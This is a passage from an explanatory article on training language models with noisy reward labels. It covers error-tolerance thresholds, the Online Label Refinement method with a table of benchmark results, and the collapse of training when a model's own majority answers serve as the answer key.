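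The backward correction doesn't solve this problem. With these average error rates, a pass becomes 1.55 and a fail becomes −0.27, so on a question with a wrong key, the wrong answer still earns more than the right one. The developer has to find out which questions have wrong keys, which the average rates don't show.

Much of the disagreement about noisy rewards comes from this difference. Zhu and Kang cite a study by Lv and colleagues in which a model kept improving with 40 per cent of its rewards reversed at random. That fits the threshold, since $J$ would still be 0.2. Zhu and Kang object that rule-based verifiers don't make this kind of random mistake, and in their BIRD experiment, errors tied to particular questions reduced performance.

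The assumption of independence doesn't explain everything. The wrong answers in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also belonged to particular questions, yet Qwen models tolerated a large share of them. One reason may be that a model doesn't learn each question separately. Yang and colleagues found that, early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong labels. A method the model learns from a sound question can also raise the probability of the right answer to a faulty one. In their analysis, the right answer keeps gaining on the wrong label as long as the share of wrong labels is below:

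$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

$G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong labels, and $\gamma$ measures how well learning carries over between questions. If the updates are equally strong, the limit is 50 per cent when $\gamma$ is 1 and 20 per cent when it is 0.25. Tolerance for errors therefore depends on the model and the subject, which may be why Llama models and graph problems gave worse results.

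### Replacing labels during training

Yang and colleagues use this early progress to repair labels. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question over several passes through the data. That answer replaces the stored label if its share has been rising and it has been the most common answer on more passes than any other. Suppose the stored label is 9, but the model's most common answer is 12, which it gives in 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of 8 attempts over five passes. The share rises by an average of about 0.09 per pass, above the threshold of 0.05 that worked best in most of their tests, so 12 becomes the new label.

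The table gives the average score on the six mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and with label refinement.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, GRPO | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

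Refinement helped in every row. With 50 per cent active wrong labels, more than 90 per cent of the answers it selected were correct. The exact gains are less certain. The refined model did better with 50 per cent active wrong labels than with 30 per cent, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs. Yang and colleagues created the errors artificially, so the method still needs to be tested on human mistakes like those in BIRD.

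The method depends on right answers becoming more common than wrong ones. An active wrong label works against this, because training rewards the wrong answer and can make it the most common one. The method then keeps the wrong label. It could even replace a correct label if a popular mistake kept becoming more frequent.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows how training can fail when a model's most common answer always serves as the answer key. Accuracy rose at first, then fell rapidly as the model produced more wrong keys and learned from them. Excluding the questions with wrong keys made training stable, but the researchers could identify those questions only because they already had the correct answers.
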